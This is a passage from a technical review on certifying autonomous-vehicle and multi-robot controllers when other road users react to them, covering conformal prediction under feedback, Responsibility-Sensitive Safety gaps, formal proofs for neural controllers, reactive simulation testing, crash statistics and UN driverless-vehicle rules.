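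These are severe failures of the statistical guarantee, but a pedestrian who leaves the tube does not necessarily collide with the car. In this simulation, she leaves it mainly because the car makes her move away, which is harmless. A pedestrian who hurries across in front of an approaching car would leave the tube in the dangerous direction, and the crash rate could then be much higher at the same coverage. Tube coverage therefore measures whether the proof's premise holds, and engineers have to count collisions separately.

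The difference is even clearer in a second simulation, in which a drone flies among five others. The corrected method reduced the radius from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, and the drone made better progress towards its goal than with the other methods. But there were no collisions with any method. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions in a swarm where every other drone did too. Two drones collide only when they come within 11.5 centimetres of each other, so a drone can leave a one-metre tube and still be far from a collision.

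The drone experiment used κ = 0.6, which is above the limit for proved convergence. The radius settled anyway, which suggests that the limit is stricter than necessary. The experiment also calculated a 90 per cent radius for each of the five drones and used the largest, which ensures only that each drone stays in its tube with that probability. In the worst case, all five might do so together only half the time. Calculating the radius from the largest error among the five drones in each flight would make the 90 per cent guarantee cover all five together.

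*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) combines scores in this way for teams of robots. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. Each mission therefore counts as one data point for each type of robot. In a simulation of ground vehicles and drones moving in formation, coverage fell below the 90 per cent target without the correction for changed behaviour. In another version, each robot adjusted its own margin but ignored changes in the others' margins, and coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth round.

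They use values of κ around 10 in this simulation. This is possible because the rule for shrinking a margin works for any κ, and only the rule for widening it requires κ < 1. However, a κ this large makes the margin shrink slowly. With κ = 10, r = 2 and q = 1, the next radius is 1.91 metres instead of 1.17. If no valid update exists, their method returns to the initial margin, which they assume is safe.

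### Sudden decisions

The main weakness of the correction is its assumption that small changes in driving have small effects. The driver who races a closing gap violates this assumption. A slight change in the ego car's speed can turn an open gap into a closing one, and he then pushes in, ending up several metres from where he would otherwise have been. No finite β bounds such a jump. The Lipschitz bound is therefore an assumption about other drivers' conduct, and it excludes many of the decisions that matter most in traffic, such as whether to cross, merge or wait.

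Even for smooth behaviour, the proven value of β can be far too large. For the simulated pedestrian, the general formula gives a β of about 190 over the simulation's five seconds, assuming that she and the car stay at least 0.8 metres apart. Under this bound, changing the car's velocity by one centimetre per second could move her by 1.9 metres, although it moves the car by at most five centimetres. The formula gives such a large value because it assumes the worst possible amplification at each of the fifty steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow engineers to estimate β from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate not being too low.

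With a slightly larger radius, the best path may also switch abruptly from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind her. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L_U for convex planning problems, in which the average of two permitted plans is also permitted. Avoiding a pedestrian isn't a convex problem, since the average of a path to her left and a path to her right may run straight into her. A slower version of their method doesn't need L_U, because it computes the actual plan for different radii and chooses the smallest radius that covers the resulting change.

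### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit accept that the intermediate rounds may be unsafe and look for the stable point. They describe one round as a map from the current distribution of encounters to the next. Conformal prediction computes a margin from the current distribution, the planner uses that margin, and the other agents' reactions produce a new distribution. The stable point is a fixed point of this map, meaning a distribution that the map leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the recordings come from the same distribution as future encounters, so the ordinary conformal guarantee holds.

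The proof that the rounds lead to a fixed point assumes that the map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two distributions closer together. Let L_CP be the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the distribution, measured by the Wasserstein distance, and let L_MPC be the most that the distribution can change per unit of change in the margin. If L_CP × L_MPC is below 1, the map is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that there is exactly one fixed point and that the rounds converge to it from any starting point.

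Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but sudden decisions can make it much larger. Suppose the prediction error is 0.2 metres for drivers who wait and 3 metres for drivers who push in. If 9 per cent push in, a radius of 0.2 metres is enough to cover 90 per cent of drivers. If 11 per cent push in, covering 90 per cent requires a radius of 3 metres. The radius grows by 2.8 metres, which is 50 times the Wasserstein distance between the two error distributions (0.02 × 2.8 = 0.056 metres).

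To steady the process, Binny and Dixit move the margin only part of the way towards its new value in each round, for example 80 per cent. The shrinking rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues does the same when κ = 0.25, but it starts from a safe radius. Binny and Dixit start with no margin, and in their simulations with two vehicles, a controller without a margin collided in 43 per cent of runs. Their procedure therefore has to be run in a simulator whose drivers react as real ones would.

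The table gives the results for three vehicles that all react to one another. Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The target was for at most 10 per cent of positions to fall outside the predicted regions.

| Method | Positions outside the region | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | not applicable | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
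| Recalibrated each round | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained each round | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The success rate rose from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent, which is the reported relative gain of up to 9.6 per cent. This gain came only with retraining, since recalibration alone succeeded slightly less often than a single calibration. Retraining probably helps because the predictor learns how the other agents react, which leaves less prediction error for the margin to cover.

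With two vehicles, the single calibration instead gave a margin so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. It succeeded in 90.5 per cent of runs and had no collisions. The two iterative methods succeeded in 96.5 and 97 per cent, but had collisions in one and three of the 200 test runs, respectively. These collision counts are too small to show whether the iterative methods are less safe, but they show that a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions.

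The guarantee holds only at the fixed point, but the process can stop before reaching it, because it ends when the margin changes by less than a set amount between rounds. In the three-vehicle simulation without retraining, the margins met this criterion after four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. A small change in the margin between rounds is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee applies.

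### When people react too strongly

In some cases, the feedback between the controller and the data is too strong for any statistical method. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) measure changes in behaviour by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. This measure handles sudden decisions better, because a small change in the controller's driving may barely alter the probability that another driver pushes in, even though pushing in moves him by metres. If the total variation between the old and new behaviour is 0.05, a margin with 90 per cent coverage before the change still has at least 85 per cent afterwards.

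Let L be the most that the total variation can change per unit of change in the predictor. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee, from any finite amount of data, predictions that are both valid and informative at the stable point in every environment with that sensitivity. (A prediction that allows every outcome is always valid, but useless.) If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with the case where there is no reaction, it needs four times as much data at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9.

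An example shows where the factor of a hundred comes from. Suppose a car yields more often the more it expects pedestrians to step out, and pedestrians step out more often the more it yields. If the car expects them to step out at a rate θ, they actually do so at a rate a + 0.9θ. The two rates match only at the stable rate, θ = 10a, which is 30 per cent for a = 0.03 and 40 per cent for a = 0.04. For any given θ, however, the actual rates in these two cases differ by only one percentage point. Engineers therefore have to measure the actual rate to within one point to locate the stable rate to within ten, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data.

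At L = 1 the rate is a + θ. If a is slightly positive, the rate drifts up until everyone steps out, and if a is slightly negative, it drifts down until nobody does. If a is close enough to zero, no fixed number of encounters is enough to determine its sign reliably. More recordings therefore can't restore the guarantee, but weakening the feedback can, for instance by making the car's yielding depend less on its own forecast.

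This result describes the worst environment with a given sensitivity, and a particular street may be much easier. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory on artificial data and a modified credit-scoring dataset, not on traffic. Still, all three analyses have the same limit of 1, for much the same reason. Repeated corrections need not converge once a correction can provoke a reaction as large as itself.

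### Reweighting, robust margins and long-run averages

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new controller may depart from a known safe one. Engineers know how often each controller would choose each action, even though they don't know how the world will respond. They can therefore give more weight to old encounters in which the car did something the new controller would do more often than the safe one.

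Reweighting the old encounters works well for the driver who races closing gaps. The old controller closed the gap in half of all encounters, and 20 per cent of those ended in a crash, while none of the others did. A controller that always closes the gap would make such encounters twice as common, so each gets a weight of 2 and the others get 0. The estimated crash rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. This estimate is correct only if drivers keep racing when the gap always closes, which we cannot learn from the old encounters.

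Reweighting also requires controllers that choose their actions at random with known probabilities, which most trained networks don't do. If the old network never closed the gap, the data contain no encounters of that kind to reweight.

Some methods allow for changes in behaviour without modelling their cause. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that behaviour depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for the observed conditions and calculate a margin from these errors. They then widen the margin to cover every distribution within a set distance of the model's, as with the ambiguity sets described earlier. In simulations with ten kinds of traffic, half of them absent from the training data, the method kept coverage at or above the 90 per cent target, with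 almost no collisions.

Rahaman and colleagues leave other agents' reactions to the ego car for future work. One could perhaps treat the controller's own assertiveness as one of the observed conditions, but the model would then need training data from several controllers that differ in assertiveness. Their simulations also confirm that coverage and safety are separate, because the car had fewer collisions when it replanned at every step than when it followed a fixed plan, even where coverage had fallen.

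Adaptive conformal methods need no assumption about why behaviour changes. In a simple version, the software widens the margin by 9 centimetres after each miss, when someone leaves the tube, and narrows it by 1 centimetre after every other encounter. The margin stays level over time only if one encounter in ten is a miss. If it always stays between 0 and 3 metres, the miss rate over 1,000 encounters must be between 7 and 13 per cent. This range holds however people behave, even if a hostile driver knows the margin.

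But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. If the margin has shrunk to almost nothing and drivers suddenly become erratic, about 33 encounters in a row can be misses before the margin reaches 3 metres. The misses may also come mostly at busy junctions, where they are most dangerous, while empty roads keep the average miss rate down. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods for this reason. These methods seem more useful for keeping a margin up to date than for certifying a controller before it drives.

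### What the recordings would have to contain

In the experiments of Mirzaeedodangeh, Binny and Cherenson and their colleagues, the reacting agents are all simulated and follow rules that the researchers programmed or trained. Feldman and colleagues used real drones and people, but the people watched a drone's flights and stopped any that looked unsafe. Feldman's team used conformal prediction to turn these judgements into a warning system that misses at most a chosen fraction of future failures. Because the people only observed the drone from outside, the experiment doesn't test what happens when people share its space and respond to it.

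Recording enough encounters on real roads is a problem. The experiments aim for 85 to 90 per cent coverage, which is far too low for a car that meets hundreds of people a day. For a miss rate of α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 encounters to give a finite margin, so a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. For 95 per cent confidence that the margin from one particular set of recordings achieves that rate, engineers need about 3 million encounters with the exact calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use, and about 1.5 trillion with the simpler formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. Whenever the controller changes, they have to collect a new set or widen the margin to account for the change.

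Recordings also can't fully represent how people respond to a controller until those people have finished adapting to it. All the iterative methods treat the encounters in one round as draws from a single distribution determined by the current controller. But a pedestrian in the tenth round may still expect the car to behave as it did in the ninth. At the learning rate in the earlier example, she has adjusted about two-thirds of the way after ten encounters and 90 per cent after 22. A company that updates its software every few weeks may therefore never record people who have fully adapted to the controller it wants to certify.

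## What this means for certifying automated driving

A company that updates its software every few weeks needs a safety argument that stays valid when the controller changes. Most driving proofs achieve this by using the worst-case game, with assumptions that limit the opponent's conduct, such as "the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s²".

### A following distance with its assumptions written in

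The best-known conduct assumptions for driving come from Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accept that no car can rule out every crash. Drivers rely on reasonable assumptions about one another, and negligence law requires them to take reasonable care (the duty of care). RSS expresses one interpretation of that duty in formulas.

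For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

with these symbols:

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- τ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time.
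- b is the least that the rear car brakes afterwards.
- B is the most that the front car brakes.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. A car at that speed covers this distance in just over two seconds.

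The only limits on the other driver are B and a rule that he doesn't reverse. As in the earlier car-following game, the result holds however he decides when to brake. If he could stop dead, the gap would have to be 68 metres. The values of τ, a and b are guarantees about the ego car. If it were guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of 24 metres would be enough.

On a busy road, each neighbouring car sets its own limit on the ego car's acceleration, and the ego car obeys the strictest. Guarantees for pairs of cars can be combined in this way, unlike those for pairs of aircraft, where turning away from one could lead towards another. They combine because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The drawback of this choice is that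 a car's protection from behind depends entirely on the driver behind.

RSS also limits sideways movement, which addresses the case of an oncoming driver who could swerve across a gap of 1.5 metres. If each car accelerates sideways at no more than 1 m/s² for half a second and then decelerates at the same rate, the two together use up only half a metre, so RSS allows them to pass. The proof doesn't cover a driver who swerves at 4 m/s². When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the resulting distance is safe if both comply.

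### When another driver takes the gap

A gap of 43 metres encourages other drivers to change lanes into it. If a car five metres long pulls into the middle of the gap at 20 m/s, the ego car has only 19 metres left, while the formula still requires 43. One of the five common-sense rules behind RSS forbids reckless cutting in, so the car that cut in is responsible for the danger. The ego car must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

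Whether the ego car can avoid a collision depends on how hard it can brake. Suppose the newcomer immediately brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego car holds its speed for half a second before responding. If the ego car can also brake at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 10 metres and stops in time. If it manages only the promised 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 35 metres and hits the newcomer.

Ordinary cut-ins leave smaller gaps than this. In the Waymo recordings described earlier, the median gap at 40 to 65 km/h was about 7.5 metres. At 54 km/h, with the same limits as before, the formula requires 24 metres even if the car cutting in is 6.9 km/h faster. So a typical cut-in puts an automated car in a state that RSS classes as dangerous.

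Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if every driver follows the rules. If only the ego car follows them, it is never to blame for a crash, but it could still crash often. Passengers care about the number of crashes, which depends on how often other drivers break the rules around this particular controller.

The controller can affect how often other drivers cut in. After a cut-in, the ego car has to drop back 24 metres to restore its distance, which opens a new gap for the next driver. One cut-in a minute reduces its progress by 2 per cent, and ten a minute reduce it by 20 per cent. Raising B to make the car safer lengthens the gap and strengthens the theorem, but it probably also leads to more cut-ins. The formula can't show whether the longer gap improves safety more than the extra cut-ins reduce it.

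RSS is designed to avoid excessive caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a reading of the law under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic. Their model therefore relies on other drivers to react and gives them a duty to do so.

They want regulators to choose the numbers. IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, covers a set of common driving situations. For each, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard a lead car may brake, but it doesn't set their values. Two companies could follow the standard while one assumes braking of up to 8 m/s² and the other up to 6 m/s², which gives gaps of 43 and 35 metres in the example.

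The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". The evidence for how people can reasonably be expected to behave comes from traffic around earlier cars, so those expectations may change when the ego controller changes, even though the physical limits of brakes and tyres stay the same.

### Proofs for a neural highway controller

A safe distance is useful only if the controller keeps it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried to prove that a neural network keeps one. They used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programmed decisions with continuous motion. If α is a program that describes the cars and φ is a property such as "the cars have not touched", then [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. The KeYmaera X software checks the proofs.

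The model has a single straight lane with one other car, which can switch at any time to any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration. The other car can't reverse or exceed the speed limit, but it isn't assumed to drive safely. The ego car checks its surroundings at least once every T seconds and can always brake at a stated minimum rate.

Under these assumptions, Prebet and colleagues proved that an ego car that starts with enough room to stop never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The proof holds for every permitted value of the constants. CORA's proof for cruise control covered only five seconds and one braking command. A second theorem covers an ego car that accelerates to escape a car coming up fast from behind. Neither theorem covers an ego car with one vehicle ahead and another behind, where the need to brake could conflict with the need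 to accelerate, a conflict that RSS avoids.

The theorems establish that any controller is safe if it takes only permitted actions. A formula derived from the proof determines whether braking, holding speed or accelerating is permitted in each state. Engineers can use the formula on the road to overrule a network, or beforehand to search for states in which the network would choose a forbidden action.

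Prebet and colleagues searched two networks and found thousands of regions of such states in both. They then ran simulations from one state in each region.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes with the simulator's normal lead car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes with a lead car that brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

These counts aren't crash rates, because every run began in a state the verifier had already flagged as a problem. A few of the second network's crashes were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps, but nearly all were real failures. The same network had not crashed in 1,000 test runs behind hard-braking cars.

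The first network handled emergency stops badly because its training included hardly any of them. The simulator used the Intelligent Driver Model, whose cars seldom brake hard. When the lead car braked hard and the ego car had only its minimum braking power, the ego car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. To train the second network, Prebet and colleagues made other cars start an emergency stop with 15 per cent probability at each control step. This improved results in ordinary tests, but they could not verify the resulting network.

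With the formula overriding forbidden actions, the first network had no crashes in the same 1,000-run test. As with Safe-visor, the proof therefore covers the network together with its supervisor, and it still holds after the network is retrained.

### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Proofs of this kind don't yet cover city driving, so most evidence about it comes from tests. The simplest test replays a recording, with every other road user following its logged path whatever the tested car does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how this affects crash counts. They ran four neural driving systems in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, first with replayed vehicles and then with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way.

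*Apollo World* (2026) made a similar comparison with its own simulator. *CaRL* (2025) steered a simulated car along a human driver's recorded path and scored it out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort.

| What the test measured | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| *AETHER*: runs with a crash that was not the tested car's fault, out of 656 | 195 | 9 |
| *AETHER*: runs with a crash that was its fault, out of 656 | 113 | 139 |
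| *Apollo World*: share of runs that pass the collision check | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| *CaRL*: score of the recorded human driver | 93.5 | 80.3 |

Almost all the crashes that disappeared in *AETHER* were rear-end collisions. The tested car drove more slowly than the person in the log, and the replayed car behind drove into it without reacting. Only 6 per cent of these crashes followed hard braking by the tested car. The rise from 113 to 139 could be due to chance, so replay mainly added crashes that no real driver would have caused.

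The human driver's score moved in the opposite direction, falling 13 points when simulated drivers replaced the real ones. The drive had been good enough in the real world, but the simulated drivers no longer did what the person had been responding to. A certifier therefore can't correct for replay by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Part of a score may also be unrelated to safety. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some scoring rules compare the car's path with the logged path and penalize any planner that chooses a different one, however well it drives.

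Anyone testing a planner in reactive traffic must choose which reactions to simulate. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) ran 13 planning programs and the replayed human driver among two kinds of simulated cars. One kind followed the rules of the Intelligent Driver Model and did not respond to vehicles in adjacent lanes. The other kind was controlled by SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, and responded to all nearby vehicles. Over eight seconds, the SMART cars stayed within 0.75 metres of the real drivers' positions on average, compared with 9.6 metres for the rule-based cars.

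In a broad set of 1,090 scenes, nearly every planner scored 2 to 8 points lower among the SMART cars than among rule-based ones. The rule-based cars left large gaps and yielded early, which raised the planners' scores. For lane changes in dense traffic, the *CaRL* planner's score fell from 66 to 29, and an older neural planner's fell from 61 to 0. These figures are rough because each comes from only ten scenes. At medium density, the *CaRL* planner's score rose from 38 to 49, probably because some SMART cars made room for it.

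The choice of traffic also affects which kind of planner looks best. In the broad set, planners trained to imitate human drivers lost more than rule-based ones, but they lost less in a set of harder scenes. Learned planners compared relatively well in *nuPlan-R* (2025), which used a different learned traffic model. *Apollo World* can vary how aggressive its simulated drivers are. In crowded scenes, the tested car crashed in 2.1 per cent of runs when those drivers were at their most cautious and in 15.6 per cent when they were at their most aggressive.

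*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that choosing the traffic model that best matches recordings is not a reliable way to settle this. Models that reproduced the recordings well had many more collisions with the tested car once it departed from what was recorded, and a model that reproduced them less well could be better at reacting. The simulated pedestrians in *AETHER* show why recordings are not enough. The rule for when they step into the road comes mostly from recorded crossings, but Li, Zhao and colleagues had to assume how much it matters whether the car yields, because the recordings contained too few examples.

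Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a more general argument against certification by simulator. A simulator's accident rate for one driving policy could match reality almost perfectly. A new policy might do something odd once in a hundred million times that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the old policy never did this, the simulator could be wrong about how people respond, and checking it against the old policy's real accident rate would not reveal the error.

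### Making dangerous driving common

Even a perfect simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful journeys. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training simulated drivers to attack the tested car and then correcting for how rare such attacks are in ordinary traffic.

The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Let s_k be the positions and speeds of all vehicles at step k, and u_k the manoeuvres of the other drivers. Each run gets the weight

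W = product over all steps k of P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

where P is the probability of those manoeuvres in ordinary driving and q is their probability in the test. To estimate the natural crash rate, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs.

For example, suppose drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the tester makes them do it half the time. Each run with a dangerous cut-in has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. If 10 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all after such a cut-in, the estimated natural crash rate is 10/1,000 × 1/5,000, or two crashes per million encounters. A direct test would need about half a million encounters to produce one crash on average.

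Feng and colleagues simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. The tested car crashed in 0.32 per cent of runs among adversarial drivers, compared with about one run in six million in natural traffic. After weighting, the adversarial runs gave an estimate of the crash rate that agreed with the one from natural traffic. They reached the precision the researchers wanted in about 91,000 runs, instead of the 190 million that natural traffic would have required. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on a test track, where 156 runs were enough, though they used a simpler model of the other drivers.

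The method gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in the natural-traffic simulation, but P comes from recordings of ordinary driving in Michigan. If people cut in dangerously twice as often in front of an automated car, the true rate in the example is four per million, and adding more runs won't correct the estimate. The simulated drivers can respond to the tested car's position and speed, but they have no memory and don't react to whether the car is automated. If a manoeuvre has zero probability under P, perhaps because nobody in the data braked in front of a driverless car to tease it, it adds nothing to the estimate.

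Importance sampling also offers a partial remedy. A tester who has kept the runs can recalculate the weights for a different P without simulating again, as long as the adversarial drivers tried the relevant manoeuvres often enough. A safety report could then give the crash rate as a function of how often people cut in.

### What millions of miles establish

Using crash records from public roads doesn't require a model of other people, because the records reflect how people actually reacted to the car. The insurers' comparison described earlier covered 50 million driverless miles. Feng and colleagues put the rate for average American drivers at 1.9 crashes per million miles, which would mean 95 crashes over that distance. With that many crashes expected, a reduction of two-thirds is far too large to be luck.

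Fatal accidents are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate one fatal accident per million hours of human driving, or about 30 million miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 19 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no more dangerous than a human driver takes about 90 million miles without one. The researchers expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower, which would require tens of billions of miles.

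They add that changing a single line of the planning software means that "the testing must start all over again". This is too strict if the change is small and people barely notice it, but the crash record alone can't show that a change is that small. A crash rate describes one controller in traffic that had adapted to it, and an update like Waymo's switch to more assertive driving can change both the controller and the traffic.

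Frequent updates also leave less evidence about each version. If each version covers 5 million miles and crashes 0.6 times per million, it will have about three crashes before the next version replaces it. Three crashes are compatible with any true rate between roughly 0.12 and 1.75 per million miles, so the company can't tell an excellent version from one that is barely better than a human driver. It can get a more precise estimate by pooling data across versions, but only if it assumes that people respond to all of them in much the same way.

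A growing fleet can change the rate without any update, partly because the cars meet one another more often. Suppose an encounter between two cars with the same software is ten times as dangerous as one between such a car and a human driver, perhaps because both cars wait and then both go. When these cars make up 1 per cent of traffic, their average risk per encounter is only 9 per cent higher than if they met only human drivers, so the early record would contain almost no sign of the problem. At 30 per cent of traffic, the average risk is 3.7 times that baseline.

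### What the rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. They aim to set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

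Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation also requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor it after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both texts told the Forum in March that the texts depend more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

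A safety case suits reactive disturbances fairly well because a company can use it to state its assumptions about how other road users will behave, with the evidence for each. A fixed test on a closed track can't show how the public will respond to a controller. But the company could also include crash estimates based on traffic around its previous software. An assessor should therefore ask which controller people were reacting to when the company collected its data, and how much their behaviour could change before the safety conclusion no longer holds.

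Older rules already contain assumptions about how other drivers behave. UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires the system to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the threshold is 0.85 seconds, or about five metres. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the car keeps its speed after cutting in, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

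Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines audits and tests with reporting in service. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and in 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. To assess a change in driving behaviour, a manufacturer would have to consider both what the car does differently and how other people will respond to it.

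Monitoring after deployment is the first chance to measure how other road users respond to the controller, but crashes are too rare to show a change quickly. A fleet that drives a million miles a week might average 0.6 crashes and 100 dangerous cut-ins in that time. If an update doubled both, the extra cut-ins would be obvious within a week, but the company would need about four months to be reasonably sure that crashes had increased. By then it would probably have replaced the software again. Regulators who want to know whether a conduct assumption still holds should therefore ask companies to count how often other people break it, before and after each update.

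## What this means for certifying teams of robots

In a warehouse full of robots, every robot is part of the disturbance that the others face. When engineers update one robot's controller, they change the conditions under which they certified its neighbours. Unlike a car maker, though, a warehouse operator can often choose the software for both robots in an encounter, so it can make them react to each other in ways that engineers can rely on in a proof.

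### Robots that sidestep each other

Suppose two robots approach each other head-on in an open hall and can't communicate. A simple avoidance program assumes that the other robot will keep its present velocity and computes which of its own robot's velocities would then lead to a collision. These form the velocity obstacle. The program picks a velocity outside it, preferably one that leads towards the goal.

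*Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) shows why avoidance works badly when each robot's program assumes the other robot will go straight. Suppose two robots pass safely if they move apart sideways at 0.4 m/s or more. Each moves to its own right at 0.4 m/s, so they separate at 0.8 m/s, twice as fast as necessary. In the next cycle, each program calculates that its robot can safely go straight because the other is moving aside. Both return to their original collision course, and the robots sway from side to side as they approach.

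The solution is for each robot to make only its share of the correction. It takes the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, which here gives 0.2 m/s sideways. Together the robots separate at exactly 0.4 m/s, and neither program calculates that it is safe to go straight again. The shares don't have to be equal. A heavily loaded robot could make a fifth of the correction and an empty one the rest.

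Van den Berg and colleagues prove that the new velocities are collision-free if both robots pass on the same side. The robots will choose the same side if each takes the permitted velocity closest to its current one. If they choose different sides, perhaps because of sensor errors, they can still end up in the "reciprocal dances" that people perform in corridors. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) describes a later variant that addresses this problem. Another successor, ORCA, has each robot make at least half of the smallest velocity change that avoids the collision. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) applies ORCA to drones.

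Sharing the correction fails if the other party doesn't react. In the example, the robot moves aside at 0.2 m/s when it needs 0.4. It makes up half of the remaining shortfall in each later cycle, but never quite reaches the clearance it needs. Van den Berg and colleagues therefore use the ordinary velocity obstacle for objects that don't react, so the robot has to know whether each neighbour will react.

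### Sharing the duty to brake

Real robots can't change velocity instantly, so a safety condition also has to account for braking. A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it isn't. The controller may let h fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

for some positive constant γ. When h reaches zero it can't fall any further, so the system stays safe. A supermartingale certificate limits an average over random noise, whereas this condition has to hold on every path.

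Suppose two robots approach head-on at 1 m/s each, and each can brake at up to 1 m/s². Let s be the gap between them and c the closing speed, which starts at 2 m/s. If both brake fully, the gap shrinks by c²/4 before they stop, so a suitable function is h = s − c²/4. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, h is zero when the gap is 1 metre, which gives each robot exactly the half metre it needs to stop. If the robots brake at rates b₁ and b₂, h changes at the rate −c + (c/2)(b₁ + b₂). With γ = 1 per second, the condition requires the following braking at a closing speed of 2 m/s.

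| Gap | h | Total braking required | Equal share per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | none | none |
| 2 m | 1 | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

The condition limits only the sum b₁ + b₂. A central computer could choose both rates, but robots that decide separately need a rule for dividing the work. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) divides it in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration, so that agile robots do more. Each robot then takes the permitted action closest to its original controller's output. If both robots meet their shares, the full condition holds and the pair is safe.

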